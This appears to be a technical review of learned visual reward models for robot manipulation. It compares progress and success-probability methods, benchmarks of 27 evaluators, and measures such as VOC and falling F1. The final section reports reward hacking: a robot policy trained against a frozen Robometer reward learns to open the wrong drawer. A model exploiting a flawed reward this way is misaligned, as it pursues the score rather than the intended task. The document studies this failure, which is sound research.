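VOC = rank correlation between the predicted scores and the true time order of the frames

A VOC of 1 means that sorting the frames by score gives their original order, and −1 means that it gives the reverse order. If four successive frames receive 10, 30, 20 and 40 percent, one neighbouring pair is out of order and the VOC is 0.8 (by Spearman's formula). A good model should have a high VOC on a good demonstration and a low one on a failed attempt, which contains repetitions and reversals. A model that tracked only elapsed time would score 1 on both, so a high VOC on demonstrations alone cannot show that a model is measuring progress.

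In the ablation that isolates shuffling, the VOC of successful runs was mostly high when frames were shuffled, while that of failed runs was spread roughly evenly over the range. With frames in order, the two distributions were nearly the same. Ma and colleagues then used a VOC above 0.5 as a test of success in six simulated two-armed tasks. This test classified 71 percent of runs correctly, compared with 62 percent when they asked the model whether the robot had succeeded.

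Shuffling makes the problem harder, so the scores are noisy. On 250 real two-armed tasks, the median VOC was only 0.12, rising to 0.37 with one solved example in the prompt. Shuffling also removes only the order of the frames and leaves the arm's postures visible, so the model might perfectly sort the frames of a robot that reached past the handle in one smooth movement. The method needs a recording to shuffle, and Ma and colleagues note that it suits tasks like wiping or stirring poorly because their frames have no unique order.

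### Rewound and repeated video

Another approach leaves elapsed time in the input but adds training examples in which it predicts the wrong label. *ReWiND* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) plays part of a demonstration forwards and then backwards. For example, rewinding a video of a robot from the moment it grasps a cup looks like the robot dropping the cup. If a 10-second demonstration runs forward for 6 seconds and back for 3, the last frame shows the scene as it was at 3 seconds, so its label is 0.3, whereas elapsed time alone would give 0.9. In general, if a demonstration of T frames runs forward to frame i and then back by k frames, the final label is (i − k)/T.

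Training minimizes the squared difference between the model's scores and these labels, along with ordinary t/T labels. It also uses videos paired with the wrong instruction, labelled 0 at every frame. Elapsed time gives the wrong score for these pairs too, although a network could learn to detect the mismatch and still use elapsed time whenever instruction and video agree. Finally, Zhang and colleagues attach a position code to the first frame only. The model needs some information about frame order to tell pushing from pulling, but codes on every frame would let it "cheat", as they put it.

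Zhang and colleagues' ablations compare two measures, both ranging from −1 to 1. The first is the VOC on successful demonstrations of tasks absent from training. The second is how well the model ranks failed, nearly successful and successful attempts at the same task. These attempts come from different stages of a policy's training.

| Version of ReWiND | VOC on unseen demonstrations | Ranking of attempts |
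|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0.79 | 0.82 |
| Without rewinding | 0.69 | 0.56 |
| Position codes on every frame | 0.85 | 0.71 |
| Without reworded instructions | 0.66 | 0.62 |

Adding position codes to every frame raised the VOC but worsened the ranking, so choosing between the two versions by VOC would have favored the one that was worse at recognizing failure. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, in which the model learns to predict a rising reward whatever the video shows. Rewinding clearly helps the ranking, but removing the reworded instructions hurt it almost as much as removing rewinding did, so a poor ranking can have causes unrelated to elapsed time. The test was also small, with six attempts for each of 17 tasks.

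Rewinding teaches a model to lower its score when movements reverse, but the robot in front of the closed drawer reverses nothing. *World Value Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) covers this case by also repeating frames. Nie and colleagues describe building sequences in which progress rises, stays level or falls by keeping, repeating or reversing frames, and training a video model to predict a distribution over the resulting progress curves. If the first 2 seconds of the drawer video play normally and the last frame then repeats for 6 seconds, the label stays at 0.2 while the clock goes to 0.8. However, a repeated frame is perfectly still, but a real stalled robot may tremble or move about without achieving anything.

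The main limit of both methods is that they only rearrange existing frames. They can show a cup returning to the table along the path it took upwards, but they can't show a cup lying on its side or a drawer jammed at an angle unless a demonstration contains such a scene.

### Comparisons and grades for failed runs

Real failures contain those scenes but have no obvious progress labels. A robot that opens a drawer halfway and then loses the handle has made some progress, but t/T does not measure how much. Judging that a successful run was better is much easier. Robometer, the model of Liang and colleagues, therefore combines time labels on successful runs with comparisons between whole runs.

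Robometer is a vision-language model with 4 billion parameters and three added outputs. The first estimates progress, with t/T as the target for demonstrations. The second estimates whether the task is complete, and the third predicts which of two videos better carries out the instruction. The training pairs for the third output include a demonstration with a failed attempt at the same task, videos of two different tasks under one instruction, and a forward video with a rewound one. Liang and colleagues reduce every video to 8 frames so that the model cannot use length as a sign of quality. The comparison trains a separate output, so it can influence the progress score only through the parts of the network that the two outputs share.

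To isolate the effect, they trained three versions on their collection of more than a million recordings and tested them on robots and scenes that were not in it. Their "VOC" is a linear correlation with time, whereas Ma and colleagues use a rank correlation. They measure ranking with Kendall's τ, the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. The table gives results for real robots, then for a smaller experiment in LIBERO, a set of simulated manipulation tasks.

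| Training | VOC | Kendall's τ | Final score, success minus failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time labels only | 0.93 / 0.96 | 0.31 / 0.63 | 0.08 / 0.11 |
| With comparisons, no failed runs | 0.95 / 0.90 | 0.54 / 0.74 | 0.24 / 0.22 |
| With comparisons and failed runs | 0.94 / 0.98 | 0.64 / 0.92 | 0.32 / 0.46 |

On the real recordings, VOC hardly changed while τ doubled. If there were no ties, the τ values would correspond to 66, 77 and 82 percent of pairs in the right order. The model trained only on time labels ordered the frames of successful videos almost perfectly, yet its final score averaged only 0.08 higher for successful runs than for failed ones.

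Liang and colleagues found the same contrast when they adapted models to RoboFAC, a dataset of robot failures and corrections. An ordinary vision-language model fine-tuned on it reached a VOC of 0.73, but its final scores for successes and failures differed by only 0.008. Without adaptation, Robometer had a lower VOC (0.65) but a larger difference (0.141). A reward based only on elapsed time would behave much like the fine-tuned model, although we can't tell from these numbers which cue the model used.

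Lee and colleagues trained RoboReward to grade episodes from 1 to 5, using failures as graded examples. According to Nie and colleagues, its data combine successful and failed robot runs with completion scores and successful demonstrations that are paired with a changed instruction or cut short. Changing the instruction helps keep the reward from following elapsed time, because the same video then gets a high grade for one task and a low grade for another. Cutting demonstrations short helps less, since a shorter clip presumably gets a lower grade and the model can still use length as a clue.

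No available experiment isolates the effect of the graded failures, but Liang and colleagues trained Robometer on RoboReward's data and reached a τ of 0.55, compared with 0.50 and 0.47 for the two sizes of RoboReward. The small difference suggests that a model can learn somewhat more from the same recordings by training on comparisons. With its own larger dataset, Robometer reached 0.64.

### Success probability in place of progress

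Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstration-Free Success-Probability Reward Learning for Generalist Robot Policies*, drop the time label altogether. Their model, eVTA₀, estimates the probability that the current attempt will succeed:

p_t = P(success | everything observed up to time t)

Unlike t/T, the probability of success cannot rise with time on average. Over all the attempts of a given policy, the probability at one moment equals the expected value of the probability at any later moment, since otherwise one could improve the earlier estimate by anticipating the change. Of the 1,600 LIBERO attempts that Wu and colleagues used for training, 890 succeeded, or 56 percent. If finished attempts keep their final value of 0 or 1, the average of the correct probabilities is 0.56 at the start, in the middle and at the end. The average rises among attempts that succeed and falls among those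 that fail. For the robot in front of the drawer, each lost second would normally lower the probability, because less time remains to finish within the limit.

The data show only whether each attempt succeeded. The obvious method, Monte Carlo regression, labels every frame of a success 1 and every frame of a failure 0. These labels are correct on average but noisy. Their variance is p(1 − p), where p is the probability of success, so it is 0.25 when success and failure are equally likely. Wu and colleagues instead use *bootstrapping*. They train the model to predict the actual outcome at the final frame and, at every earlier frame, to match the estimate that a slowly changing copy of the model gives for the next frame. They also give partial credit to failures that closely resemble successes, such as a run that was nearly complete when time ran out.

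A second measure, VROC, tests whether the score depends on elapsed time. It is high when the score falls as a demonstration plays backwards. A score that tracked only elapsed time would have a VOC of 1 and a VROC of −1. The table includes TOPReward, which prompts a vision-language model to judge whether a video completes the task and uses the probability of the answer "true" as its score. MetaWorld is another simulated set of manipulation tasks.

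| Model | LIBERO, VOC / VROC | MetaWorld, VOC / VROC |
|---|---|---|
| TOPReward (4 billion parameters) | 0.71 / −0.58 | 0.79 / −0.81 |
| GVL, with GPT-5 | 0.74 / 0.48 | 0.64 / 0.35 |
| Robometer, fine-tuned | 0.98 / 0.61 | 0.77 / 0.15 |
| eVTA₀ | 0.84 / 0.77 | 0.80 / 0.44 |

On MetaWorld, TOPReward's score rose about as consistently when the robot undid the task as when it performed it. Robometer was trained on rewound videos but still responded only weakly to reversed MetaWorld demonstrations.

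Wu and colleagues did not test the effect of changing only the target from progress to success probability, so the table can't show how much the target contributes. Their model learned from attempts by the same policy that later supplied the attempts for the test of telling successes from failures, while they adapted Robometer with 400 demonstrations and 452 failures made by disturbing the recorded actions. Their model may owe part of its lead to familiarity with that policy's typical mistakes.

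In a narrower ablation, replacing bootstrapping with Monte Carlo labels lowered the average VOC on LIBERO from 0.84 to 0.37 and VROC from 0.77 to 0.37, but the score for ranking successes and failures fell only from 0.98 to 0.93. The Monte Carlo version could still distinguish successes from failures but gave poor feedback during an attempt. In another ablation, extending the model's input from one frame to five improved all three measures. Beyond five frames, VOC generally kept rising, while VROC and the ranking got worse. Wu and colleagues suggest that a long history preserves the memory of earlier success after the robot has begun to go wrong. A longer history could also make it easier for the model to infer how much time has passed.

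Unlike a measure of the task state, a success probability depends on the policy. The same half-open drawer gets a higher probability if the robot usually finishes the task, so a frozen model goes out of date as the policy improves. In two real tasks, Wu and colleagues retrained the model halfway through on the policy's new attempts, and success rose from 62 of 100 trials to 85. With the same number of attempts but only one round of reward training, success reached 75 of 100.

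### Relations between moments of the same run

Comparing two whole runs does not show when the worse one went wrong. The robot may grasp an object perfectly in a run that fails, or drop a cup in one that succeeds. Event2Reward therefore compares moments within a run, so nobody has to assign each moment an exact score. If the robot drops a cup and picks it up again, the score after the drop should be lower than the scores before the drop and after the recovery.

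For such an event, the training loss is

loss = max(0, p − min(p_before, p_recovered) + m)²

where p is the score after the drop and m is a margin. Suppose that the scores are 0.60 before the drop, 0.70 after it and 0.75 after the recovery, with a margin of 0.10. The loss is (0.70 − 0.60 + 0.10)², or 0.04, and it disappears once the score after the drop is 0.50 or lower. During a stall, the loss penalizes scores that move too far from their level at the start, which is exactly the correction that the drawer example needs. Successful runs without such events keep their t/T labels.

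Nie and colleagues collected the events from about 100,000 real robot recordings. The language model GPT-5.6 Sol and human annotators marked them independently. On 8,146 recordings from one source, the model and the annotators agreed on the main type of event in 88 percent of cases.

The ablation started every version from the same model, which had been trained on time labels, and used each resulting reward to train policies on four LIBERO tasks with five random seeds. The score is the success rate averaged over policy training.

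| Continued training of the reward model | Average success |
|---|---|
| Time labels only | 19.6% |
| Time labels and comparisons of whole runs | 19.4% |
| Time labels and relations within runs | 36.7% |
| The same data mixture, relation loss switched off | 19.1% |

The last row rules out the new data mixture as the cause of the improvement. The second row appears to conflict with Robometer's ablation, in which comparisons of whole runs helped a great deal, but the two experiments measured different things. Robometer's comparisons improved the ranking of final scores, whereas Nie and colleagues rewarded the policy for changes from one moment to the next, and comparisons of whole runs provide little information about those changes. Four tasks is also a small sample, and Liang and colleagues found that policies learned faster with comparisons in two other LIBERO tasks.

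Nie and colleagues also tried continuing with relations alone. That version satisfied the most relations on unseen failures, 59 percent against 42 percent for time labels only. But its scores were all close to zero and varied within a run by just 0.002 on average, so they provided almost no reward. With both kinds of label, the model satisfied 54 percent of the relations and its scores varied by 0.51. The time labels thus supplied the scale that the relations lacked. This combined version was the best reward model, but it violated nearly half of the relations, so it must often have missed a loss of progress.

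### The case for failure data

As with the cup-stacking robot, more smooth, successful demonstrations do not help, because the task advances as time passes in all of them. Separating elapsed time from task state requires recordings in which time passes without progress, which a policy in training produces constantly.

Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026) state this conclusion in their title, *Good Embodied Reward Models Need Bad Behavior Data*. According to *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026), Tian and colleagues found on a real robot that learned reward models gave too much reward to behaviour that human judges rejected because it was unsafe or only looked like the task. This error is not limited to stalling. When a robot pulls hard at the front of the drawer, or makes the right movement beside the handle, the model receives the cues of motion, time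 and posture together, and a demonstration set contains nothing that would teach it to withhold the reward.

The usual objection to using recorded failures is the effort of collecting them. Zhang and colleagues chose rewinding because recording deliberate failures burdens demonstrators and existing datasets often contain none. The objection is weaker for failures that robots produce anyway. Liang and colleagues took failures from earlier policy runs and failure-detection datasets, and needed no new human labels to compare them with successes. They also cite evidence that failed runs bring a pretrained model's scores closer to human judgements, even when the runs appear only as examples in its prompt.

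Coverage is a harder problem, because a model can learn to reject the failures it has seen and still accept a new one, and training a policy on the reward tends to produce new ones. This is a reason to collect failures from that policy, as Wu and colleagues did, rather than rely on a large fixed collection.

Robometer's ablation also shows that failure data account for only part of the improvement. On real robots, adding comparisons alone raised the ranking score from 0.31 to 0.54, and adding failed runs then raised it to 0.64. The comparisons with rewound videos and other tasks had already supplied many examples in which elapsed time did not match progress. In the LIBERO experiment, the failed runs contributed more, raising the score from 0.74 to 0.92. Those runs came from the same simulator as the test, so they probably resembled its failures more closely.

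### When time labels are good enough

Rewards learned from time labels have helped train useful robots. With ReWiND's reward, an hour of practice raised a real two-armed robot's average success over five tasks from 12 to 68 percent. In simulation, policies reached 79 percent success on unseen tasks, about twice as high as with the best competing reward. As Zhang and colleagues note in their survey, a reward can improve a policy without measuring progress faithfully. These experiments also had several features that limited the harm a reward could do by tracking elapsed time instead of progress.

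A separate signal of success mattered most. In ReWiND's experiments on the real robot, a person marked each success, which earned a bonus and ended the attempt, so the learned score only had to guide the robot up to that point. Zhang and colleagues could not get this signal by setting a threshold on the score, because the score's range differed between unseen tasks.

The policy also started from demonstrations, and the training method for the real robot discouraged it from moving far from its starting behaviour. When behaviour stays close to the demonstrations, elapsed time does indicate progress. Because of the same restriction, ReWiND did not help a policy that began by confidently doing the wrong task.

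A reward that only tracks elapsed time is harmless in some uses. Ma and colleagues used GVL to weight the steps of successful demonstrations, giving each step a weight of exp(τ(v′ − v)), where v and v′ are the scores before and after the step and τ is a constant. If the score rises steadily with time, all the weights are equal and the method reduces to ordinary imitation. Noisy scores can make it worse than ordinary imitation. In the two real tasks where GVL's VOC was below 0.2, weighting lowered success from 6 to 4 and from 7 to 4.67 out of 10.

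The defence is weakest when a policy explores widely, when the learned score must also decide whether the task is finished, or when the robot often has to recover from mistakes. In their survey, Liang and colleagues tested 27 evaluators in the same way and found that scores given during a run followed the run's course more closely than the state of the task. The wrong-object failures in *CriticHack* arose while policies optimized a frozen reward. Adding corrections to time labels need not take long. For their real robots, Nie and colleagues marked the events in five imperfect runs per task, which took about a minute. After 30 minutes of practice, policies trained with the resulting reward succeeded in 60 percent of attempts at three insertion tasks, compared with 38 percent for policies trained with a Robometer reward adapted to the same runs.

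## A test of 27 robot reward models where time and task state diverge

In *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era*, Liang and colleagues collected real robot runs in which elapsed time and task state diverge, and tested whether the scores of 27 evaluators follow time or task state. A control that used only elapsed time had a perfect value-order correlation (VOC), higher than any evaluator's, but its score never fell when a robot lost progress, and it gave finished and unfinished tasks the same final score. The best evaluators ranked whole runs well, but none of them reliably lowered its score when a robot lost progress.

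Nineteen of the 27 reward models are specialized evaluators, including Robometer, RoboReward and TOPReward. Seven are general vision-language models, such as GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5. The last, Jev 1.14, returns probabilities over a fixed set of answers.

### Real runs and labels that can fall

The benchmark, RRM-Bench-1K, has 1,117 videos of 52 tasks and five types of robot, three with one arm and two with two arms. All the videos come from one platform, RoboChallenge, which runs learned policies on standard tasks, so the policies' failures were not staged. Many videos repeat a run shown in another video, but from a different camera or with a narrower instruction. The study's counts imply fewer than 220 separate runs, so the evidence is thinner than the number of videos suggests.

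To label a run, Liang and colleagues first list the conditions in the task's instruction, such as where each object belongs. Annotators then mark when the robot meets a condition, fails an attempt or undoes something, and a program converts these marks into a score over time. The program gives temporary credit for an attempt and withdraws it if the attempt fails. It also withdraws credit for a placement that has to last if the robot undoes it.

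In one run, a robot putting books back swept the shelf off the table after 19.6 seconds, along with a book it had already shelved. The label fell to 0. A second label, which adds up completed actions and ignores later losses, ended at 0.25. Liang and colleagues plotted the scores of nine evaluators on this run. Five dropped to 0.05 or below when the shelf fell, but two ended higher than they had been before it fell.

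### Four contrast suites

Runs in which time and task state clearly diverge are rare, so the benchmark gathers them into four suites. Each suite compares either a run that deserves credit with one that has the usual signs of success but doesn't deserve it, or a clear view of a run with a poor view.

*Action–Effect* contains movements that look right but achieve nothing. In one video, a robot goes through the motion of watering a plant without watering it, and the can later tips over. Six of the nine plotted evaluators kept or raised their scores after the failed watering.

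*Semantic/Ordered Constraint* contains cases where a robot competently handles the wrong object, delivers an object to the wrong place or does steps in the wrong order. When a robot released a product into the wrong basket, Claude Opus 5.5's progress estimate rose to full completion. Of the nine evaluators, only VLAC-Cut, a specialized model with 30 billion parameters, gave a final estimate near zero.

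*Persistence/Reversal* compares conditions that last with conditions the robot achieves and then loses, as with the book on the shelf. In one run, the robot fails three times to put a flower in a vase before two flowers stay, so the correct final score is 0.5. VLAC-Cut had detected the wrong basket, but its score rose through all three of these failures.

*Visibility* compares scores for the same run filmed by different cameras. A robot opens a drawer, puts a bottle opener inside and closes it. The front camera shows every step, while the wrist camera faces the front of the drawer and misses the placement. Claude Opus 5.5 gave a final score of 1.00 from the front view and 0.04 from the wrist view. Withholding credit is better than giving it without evidence, but a score of 0.04 could also mean that the robot failed, and none of the evaluators could report that it lacked the evidence to judge.

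### Measuring rises and falls

The main measure is a direction test that Liang and colleagues adapted from RoboPulse++, a benchmark in *PRM-as-a-Judge 1.5* (2026). The test compares moments one second apart and, whenever the label rises or falls between them, checks that the evaluator's score moves the same way. It covers 17,381 such transitions, of which 1,702 are falls.

Precision is the share of predicted falls that are real, and recall is the share of real falls that the evaluator predicts. They combine into

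falling F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Rising F1 is calculated the same way for rises, and *Macro-F1* is the average of the two. A score that stays the same counts as a miss in either direction.

Plain accuracy would be misleading because a predictor that always answers "rising" is right for the nine in ten transitions that are rises. Its falling F1 is 0, but its Macro-F1 of 0.474 is higher than that of nine of the 18 specialized evaluators that work from a single camera. A predictor that always answered "falling" would have a falling F1 of 0.18, which is a useful floor when reading the results.

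A separate measure, Kendall's τ, compares final scores with how much of the task each run completed. Liang and colleagues calculate it within each task and then average the results. They calculate VOC on successful runs, using the linear version as in Robometer's evaluation.

### An elapsed-time control with a perfect VOC

| Evaluator | VOC | Endpoint agreement (τ) | Falling F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
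| Elapsed time only | 1.000 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, whole sequence | 0.929 | 0.646 | 0.354 |
| Flora-Rewarder | 0.915 | 0.572 | 0.252 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, whole sequence | 0.898 | 0.695 | 0.366 |
| Robometer-4B | 0.832 | 0.473 | 0.214 |
| RoboReward-4B | 0.807 | 0.314 | 0.072 |
| VLAC-Cut | 0.695 | 0.261 | 0.272 |

The first row follows from the definitions. The control's score never goes down and ends at the same value in every run, so it cannot rank the runs. Only testing can show whether real models have the same weakness.

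RoboReward has the fourth-highest VOC of the specialized evaluators but the lowest falling F1, well below the 0.18 that comes from always answering "falling". VLAC-Cut has a lower VOC than RoboReward but the highest falling F1 of any specialized evaluator with a single camera. Across all 18 of these evaluators, the rank correlation between VOC and falling F1 is 0.38. In 52 of the 153 possible pairs, the model with the higher VOC has the lower falling F1, so choosing by VOC would pick the model that is worse at detecting losses about a third of the time. This is better than chance but a poor basis for choosing a model. For the seven general models, the correlation is higher, at 0.71.

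VOC can also change very little when progress estimates improve. *UR-VC* (2026) corrects time-based labels for a robot that handles cloth, so that estimated progress can drop when, for example, a slipping grasp puts wrinkles back. At 13.4 percent of frames, the corrected estimate declined over the following 1.7 seconds or so, yet its overall correlation with elapsed time was still 0.98. The uncorrected labels would therefore score slightly higher on VOC. In their survey of progress rewards, Zhang and colleagues treat temporal ordering, success detection and policy performance as tests of different properties.

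Liang and colleagues also tested whether the scores followed elapsed time or the task state. They correlated each evaluator's scores with both in the 131 runs where the task state falls at some point or ends short of completion. For 17 of the 27 evaluators, the correlation with time was higher than the correlation with the task state in most of these runs.

That count alone is weak evidence, since an even split would give 13 or 14. The results for individual models are more convincing. Elapsed time had the higher correlation in 75 percent of runs for Robometer and in 69 to 70 percent for RoboReward and Flora-Rewarder, but in only 39 percent for GPT-6.1 Sol. But the median difference between the two correlations was at most 0.05 for every evaluator. The models lean towards elapsed time, though few if any simply reproduce it.

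### Missed falls and false alarms

An evaluator can have a low falling F1 without following elapsed time. RoboReward's score stayed the same in 73 percent of the transitions, largely because it has only five grades and most changes are too small to shift the grade. Flora-Rewarder also grades from 1 to 5, but Liang and colleagues averaged its possible grades, weighted by their probabilities, so its score can change by small amounts. This may explain part of the gap between the two models.

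Most of the 18 specialized evaluators had the opposite fault of lowering their scores too often. Fifteen lowered them in 14 to 44 percent of the transitions, although the task state fell in under 10 percent. For 17 of the 18, only 11 to 21 percent of the predicted falls were real, compared with 10 percent for random guessing. Unlike elapsed time, these scores are noisy, and using them as rewards would often penalize a robot for making progress.

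Given a whole video at once, the general models seldom predicted a fall. When GPT-6.1 Sol predicted one, it was right 74 percent of the time, but it detected only 24 percent of the real falls, and none of the other six models detected more.

Some misses probably come from how the models sample video. Robometer scores eight evenly spaced frames, and Liang and colleagues interpolated the scores between them. The frames are about two seconds apart in a typical benchmark video, which lasts about 15 seconds, and nearly 16 seconds apart in the longest. If the robot drops something and picks it up again between two frames, the score cannot reflect it.

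The labels also need caution. About half of the falls, 863, mark the end of a failed attempt, when the labelling program removes temporary credit that a reasonable evaluator might never have given. Another 704 follow a drop or a failed release, which are visible physical events. Only 66 follow the loss of something the robot had already achieved, and those come from seven runs. Robometer detected 55 percent of these losses, VLAC-Cut 15 percent and RoboReward none, but seven runs are too few for the exact figures to mean much.

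### Why a wrong placement is harder to catch than a drop

A model that lowers its score at random in 30 percent of transitions will catch 30 percent of falls of any kind. Liang and colleagues therefore compared how often each evaluator caught a particular kind of fall with its base rate, which is how often it predicted a fall at all. Every general model beat its base rate by 10 to 36 percentage points after drops and failed releases, but none beat it by more than 4 points after placements in the wrong location. When these models received whole videos, they caught at most 6 percent of the wrong placements.

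A drop looks like a setback in any task, because the object leaves the gripper too early and lands where it plainly should not. In a wrong placement, the robot grasps, carries and sets down the object exactly as in a successful run. The label marks the setback at the moment of release, which is when the robot would complete the task in a successful run. To recognise the error, an evaluator has to identify the container and check it against the instruction.

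Training on rewound videos and mismatched instructions doesn't teach models to detect wrong placements very well, because a wrong placement changes only one relation in the scene, without reversing any movement or altering the instruction. Specialized models did somewhat better than general ones. Robometer beat its base rate by 19 points, perhaps because its training includes comparisons with real failed runs, but no model detected more than half of the 54 wrong placements.

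General models can also give credit for actions that leave the task state unchanged. In 922 transitions, the label that counts completed actions rose while the task-state label stayed flat. When comparing adjacent frames, GPT-6.1 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5.5 predicted a rise in these transitions 9 to 10 percentage points more often than when both labels were flat.

### Choosing among finished runs

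Judging a finished run is easier than tracking progress during it, because the evaluator does not have to place each gain and loss at the right moment. For 28 tasks, the benchmark includes runs that completed different amounts of the work. GPT-6.1 Sol gave the most complete run the highest final score in 85 percent of these tasks, and Flora-Rewarder did so in 75 percent. TOPReward did so in 38 percent, below the 44 percent expected from choosing at random.

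The scores also worked as a filter. When Liang and colleagues kept the 10 percent of runs with the highest final scores from each evaluator, all of Robometer's selections were fully complete, as were 93 percent of RoboReward's and 87 percent of GPT-6.1 Sol's, compared with 47 percent of a random selection. This test pools all the tasks, so an evaluator could do better by giving high scores to tasks that robots usually complete, but the comparison within tasks rules that out.

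RoboReward could be used to pick good recordings for training a policy, but it was so poor at detecting falls that it should not be used to give a reward at every second. VLAC-Cut, by contrast, was the best specialized model at detecting falls from one camera, but it gave half of the 34 failed runs in the Action–Effect and Semantic/Ordered Constraint suites a final score at least as high as the median for completed runs of the same task. Flora-Rewarder did this for 3 percent of them, GPT-6.1 Sol for 6 percent and Robometer for 9 percent.

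### Changing the query or the camera

Liang and colleagues queried the general models in two ways. In a *Pair* query, they showed the model two frames one second apart and asked whether the task had advanced or gone backwards. In a *Sequence* query, they showed it the whole video and asked for a percentage at every frame. In both prompts, they warned that elapsed time alone is not evidence of progress.

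| Model | Query | Falling precision | Falling recall | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | Pair | 0.326 | 0.355 | 0.632 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | Sequence | 0.736 | 0.244 | 0.553 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Pair | 0.264 | 0.331 | 0.603 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Sequence | 0.697 | 0.237 | 0.624 |

GPT-6.1 Sol has the higher Macro-F1 with Pair queries and Claude Opus 5.5 with Sequence queries, so their ranking depends on the query type. For all seven general models, Sequence queries produced fewer false alarms and more missed falls than Pair queries. This is partly because a Pair query forces a choice between rise and fall, whereas a Sequence query lets a model repeat the same percentage, which the test counts as a miss.

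Ma and colleagues proposed shuffling the frames as a remedy in Generative Value Learning. With shuffled frames, Gemini 3.8 Flash caught 42 percent of the falls, compared with 20 percent when the frames were in order. But only 17 percent of the falls it predicted were real, compared with 69 percent in order, and its falling F1 was lower, at 0.240 compared with 0.305. The two prompts also differ in other ways, so shuffling may not be the only cause.

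A better view can help more than a different query. With three synchronized cameras, GPT-6.1 Sol's F1 for the falling class on Pair queries rose from 0.348 to 0.514 on the 205 clips that allowed the comparison. Hiding the decisive view lowered Macro-F1 for 24 of 26 evaluators. Some falls must therefore be missed because the evaluator can't see the event, and better progress labels would not fix those misses.

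In 22 videos, the camera shows nothing of the task. With Sequence queries, the general models sensibly kept their scores nearly constant on these videos, but the direction test counts this as an error because the task was advancing out of view. With Pair queries, six of the seven still reported a rise in 55 to 99 percent of the transitions, although the format did not let them abstain.

### A second benchmark

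In *RoboValue*, Liu, Du and colleagues (2026) tested several of the same models on 35 tasks for two-armed robots, 15 simulated and 20 real. People controlled the robots and produced the failures deliberately, which makes the comparisons cleaner but the mistakes less natural.

One of the test's measures, *Cycle-VOC*, uses a successful video played forwards and then backwards as one continuous sequence. It averages the first half's VOC with the second half's VROC, which is high when the score falls. A score based on elapsed time has a Cycle-VOC of 0.

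Another measure uses real setbacks. The robot makes a mistake and then carries on, corrects it, or tries to correct it and fails. A run passes if the score moves in the right direction at every stage. A score based only on elapsed time would never pass, because it always rises and a passing score must first fall. Choosing each direction by coin toss would give a pass rate of about 17 percent.

| Model | VOC | Cycle-VOC | Failure and recovery, passed |
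|---|---|---|---|
| TOPReward-32B | 0.94 | 0.25 | 16.0% |
| RoboReward-4B | 0.83 | 0.44 | 3.1% |
| Robometer-4B | 0.86 | 0.89 | 24.8% |
| Flora | 0.94 | 0.83 | 26.5% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.99 | 0.96 | 32.5% |

The results for TOPReward and RoboReward support Liang and colleagues. If each model's correlation in the forward half is about the same as its ordinary VOC, TOPReward's correlation in the reversed half must be about −0.4, so its score tended to keep rising while the robot undid the task. RoboReward's correlation in the reversed half would be close to 0.

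Robometer can score 0.89 on Cycle-VOC but only 0.214 on falling F1 because the two tests make different demands. Cycle-VOC gives credit for a general decline over half a video, and Robometer was trained on similar rewound videos. The direction test requires the right response within a second to events that the robot causes while time runs forward. GPT-6.1 Sol also handled reversed video almost perfectly but passed only a third of the failure and recovery runs. Reversed playback is therefore a good way to expose a model that follows elapsed time, but a model that handles it well may still misjudge a real setback.

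The benchmarks also appear to disagree about RoboReward's final scores. RoboReward was an excellent filter in the other study, but in RoboValue it gave the successful run a higher final score than the unsuccessful one in only 28 percent of pairs, which is worse than chance. Ties probably account for much of the disagreement, because RoboReward has only five grades and Liu and colleagues count a pair as correct only if the successful run scores strictly higher.

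Both studies found that the instruction has little effect on the scores from Robo-Dopamine, a family of models that compare pairs of images. Liu and colleagues kept the video and changed the object, action, placement or constraint in the instruction. Each Robo-Dopamine model gave exactly the same increase in score for both instructions in more than half of these comparisons. Liang and colleagues narrowed the instruction to a part of the task that the robot had already finished. The four Robo-Dopamine models scored the narrower task above the unfinished whole in only 29 to 38 percent of cases, compared with 68 to 90 percent for the general models. Yet the two newer Robo-Dopamine models were among those whose scores followed elapsed time least, so a model's scores can largely avoid that cue and still depend little on which task the robot was supposed to do.

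The models also look better at judging placement when the test changes the instruction. From the beginning to the end of a successful video, GPT-6.1 Sol's score rose more with the correct instruction than with one naming the wrong placement in 87 percent of cases, and Robometer's did so in 71 percent. When the instruction named the wrong object, the figures were 61 and 54 percent. The models' scores often favour the correct destination for a finished run, even though they rarely fall at the moment a robot puts something in the wrong place.

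## Training a robot policy against a learned visual reward

On recorded runs, Robometer and other reward models often gave a robot credit for performing the right action on the wrong object. A policy trained on such scores can learn to act on the wrong object. In *CriticHack*, researchers fine-tuned a simulated robot to open the middle drawer of a cabinet, using a frozen Robometer as the reward. The robot's success rate rose by about 10 percentage points, but the rate at which it opened the upper drawer instead rose by about 11 points. Training on the simulator's own measure of the task raised only the success rate.

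### The drawer experiment

The robot used a diffusion policy, a network that refines random noise in steps into a short sequence of movements. The policy had learned only from demonstrations. It opened the middle drawer by the required 54 mm in 17.2 percent of attempts. In another 14.1 percent, it failed to do this but pulled the upper drawer, which was already partly open, more than 20 mm further. The researchers call this a *wrong-object failure*. Most of the remaining attempts achieved little.

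Each training run then used 5,040 attempts. After each attempt, Robometer received eight camera frames and the instruction "open the middle drawer", and its estimated probability of success became the reward. Its separate progress score, which is learned from elapsed time, was not used. The control runs had the same starting policy, training algorithm (PPO) and number of attempts, but their reward was how far the middle drawer had opened, as a fraction of 54 mm. The simulator recorded which drawers had moved, but Robometer did not receive this information.

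The researchers also ran some of the resulting policies on a real robot arm, without further training. The table gives the percentage of attempts with each outcome.

| Reward used in training | Success, simulated | Wrong object, simulated | Success, real | Wrong object, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 17.2 | 14.1 | 10.8 | 8.3 |
| Robometer | 27.4 | 25.0 | 17.5 | 24.2 |
| RoboReward-8B | 23.1 | 25.7 | – | – |
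| Opening of the middle drawer | 31.1 | 15.7 | 20.0 | 10.0 |

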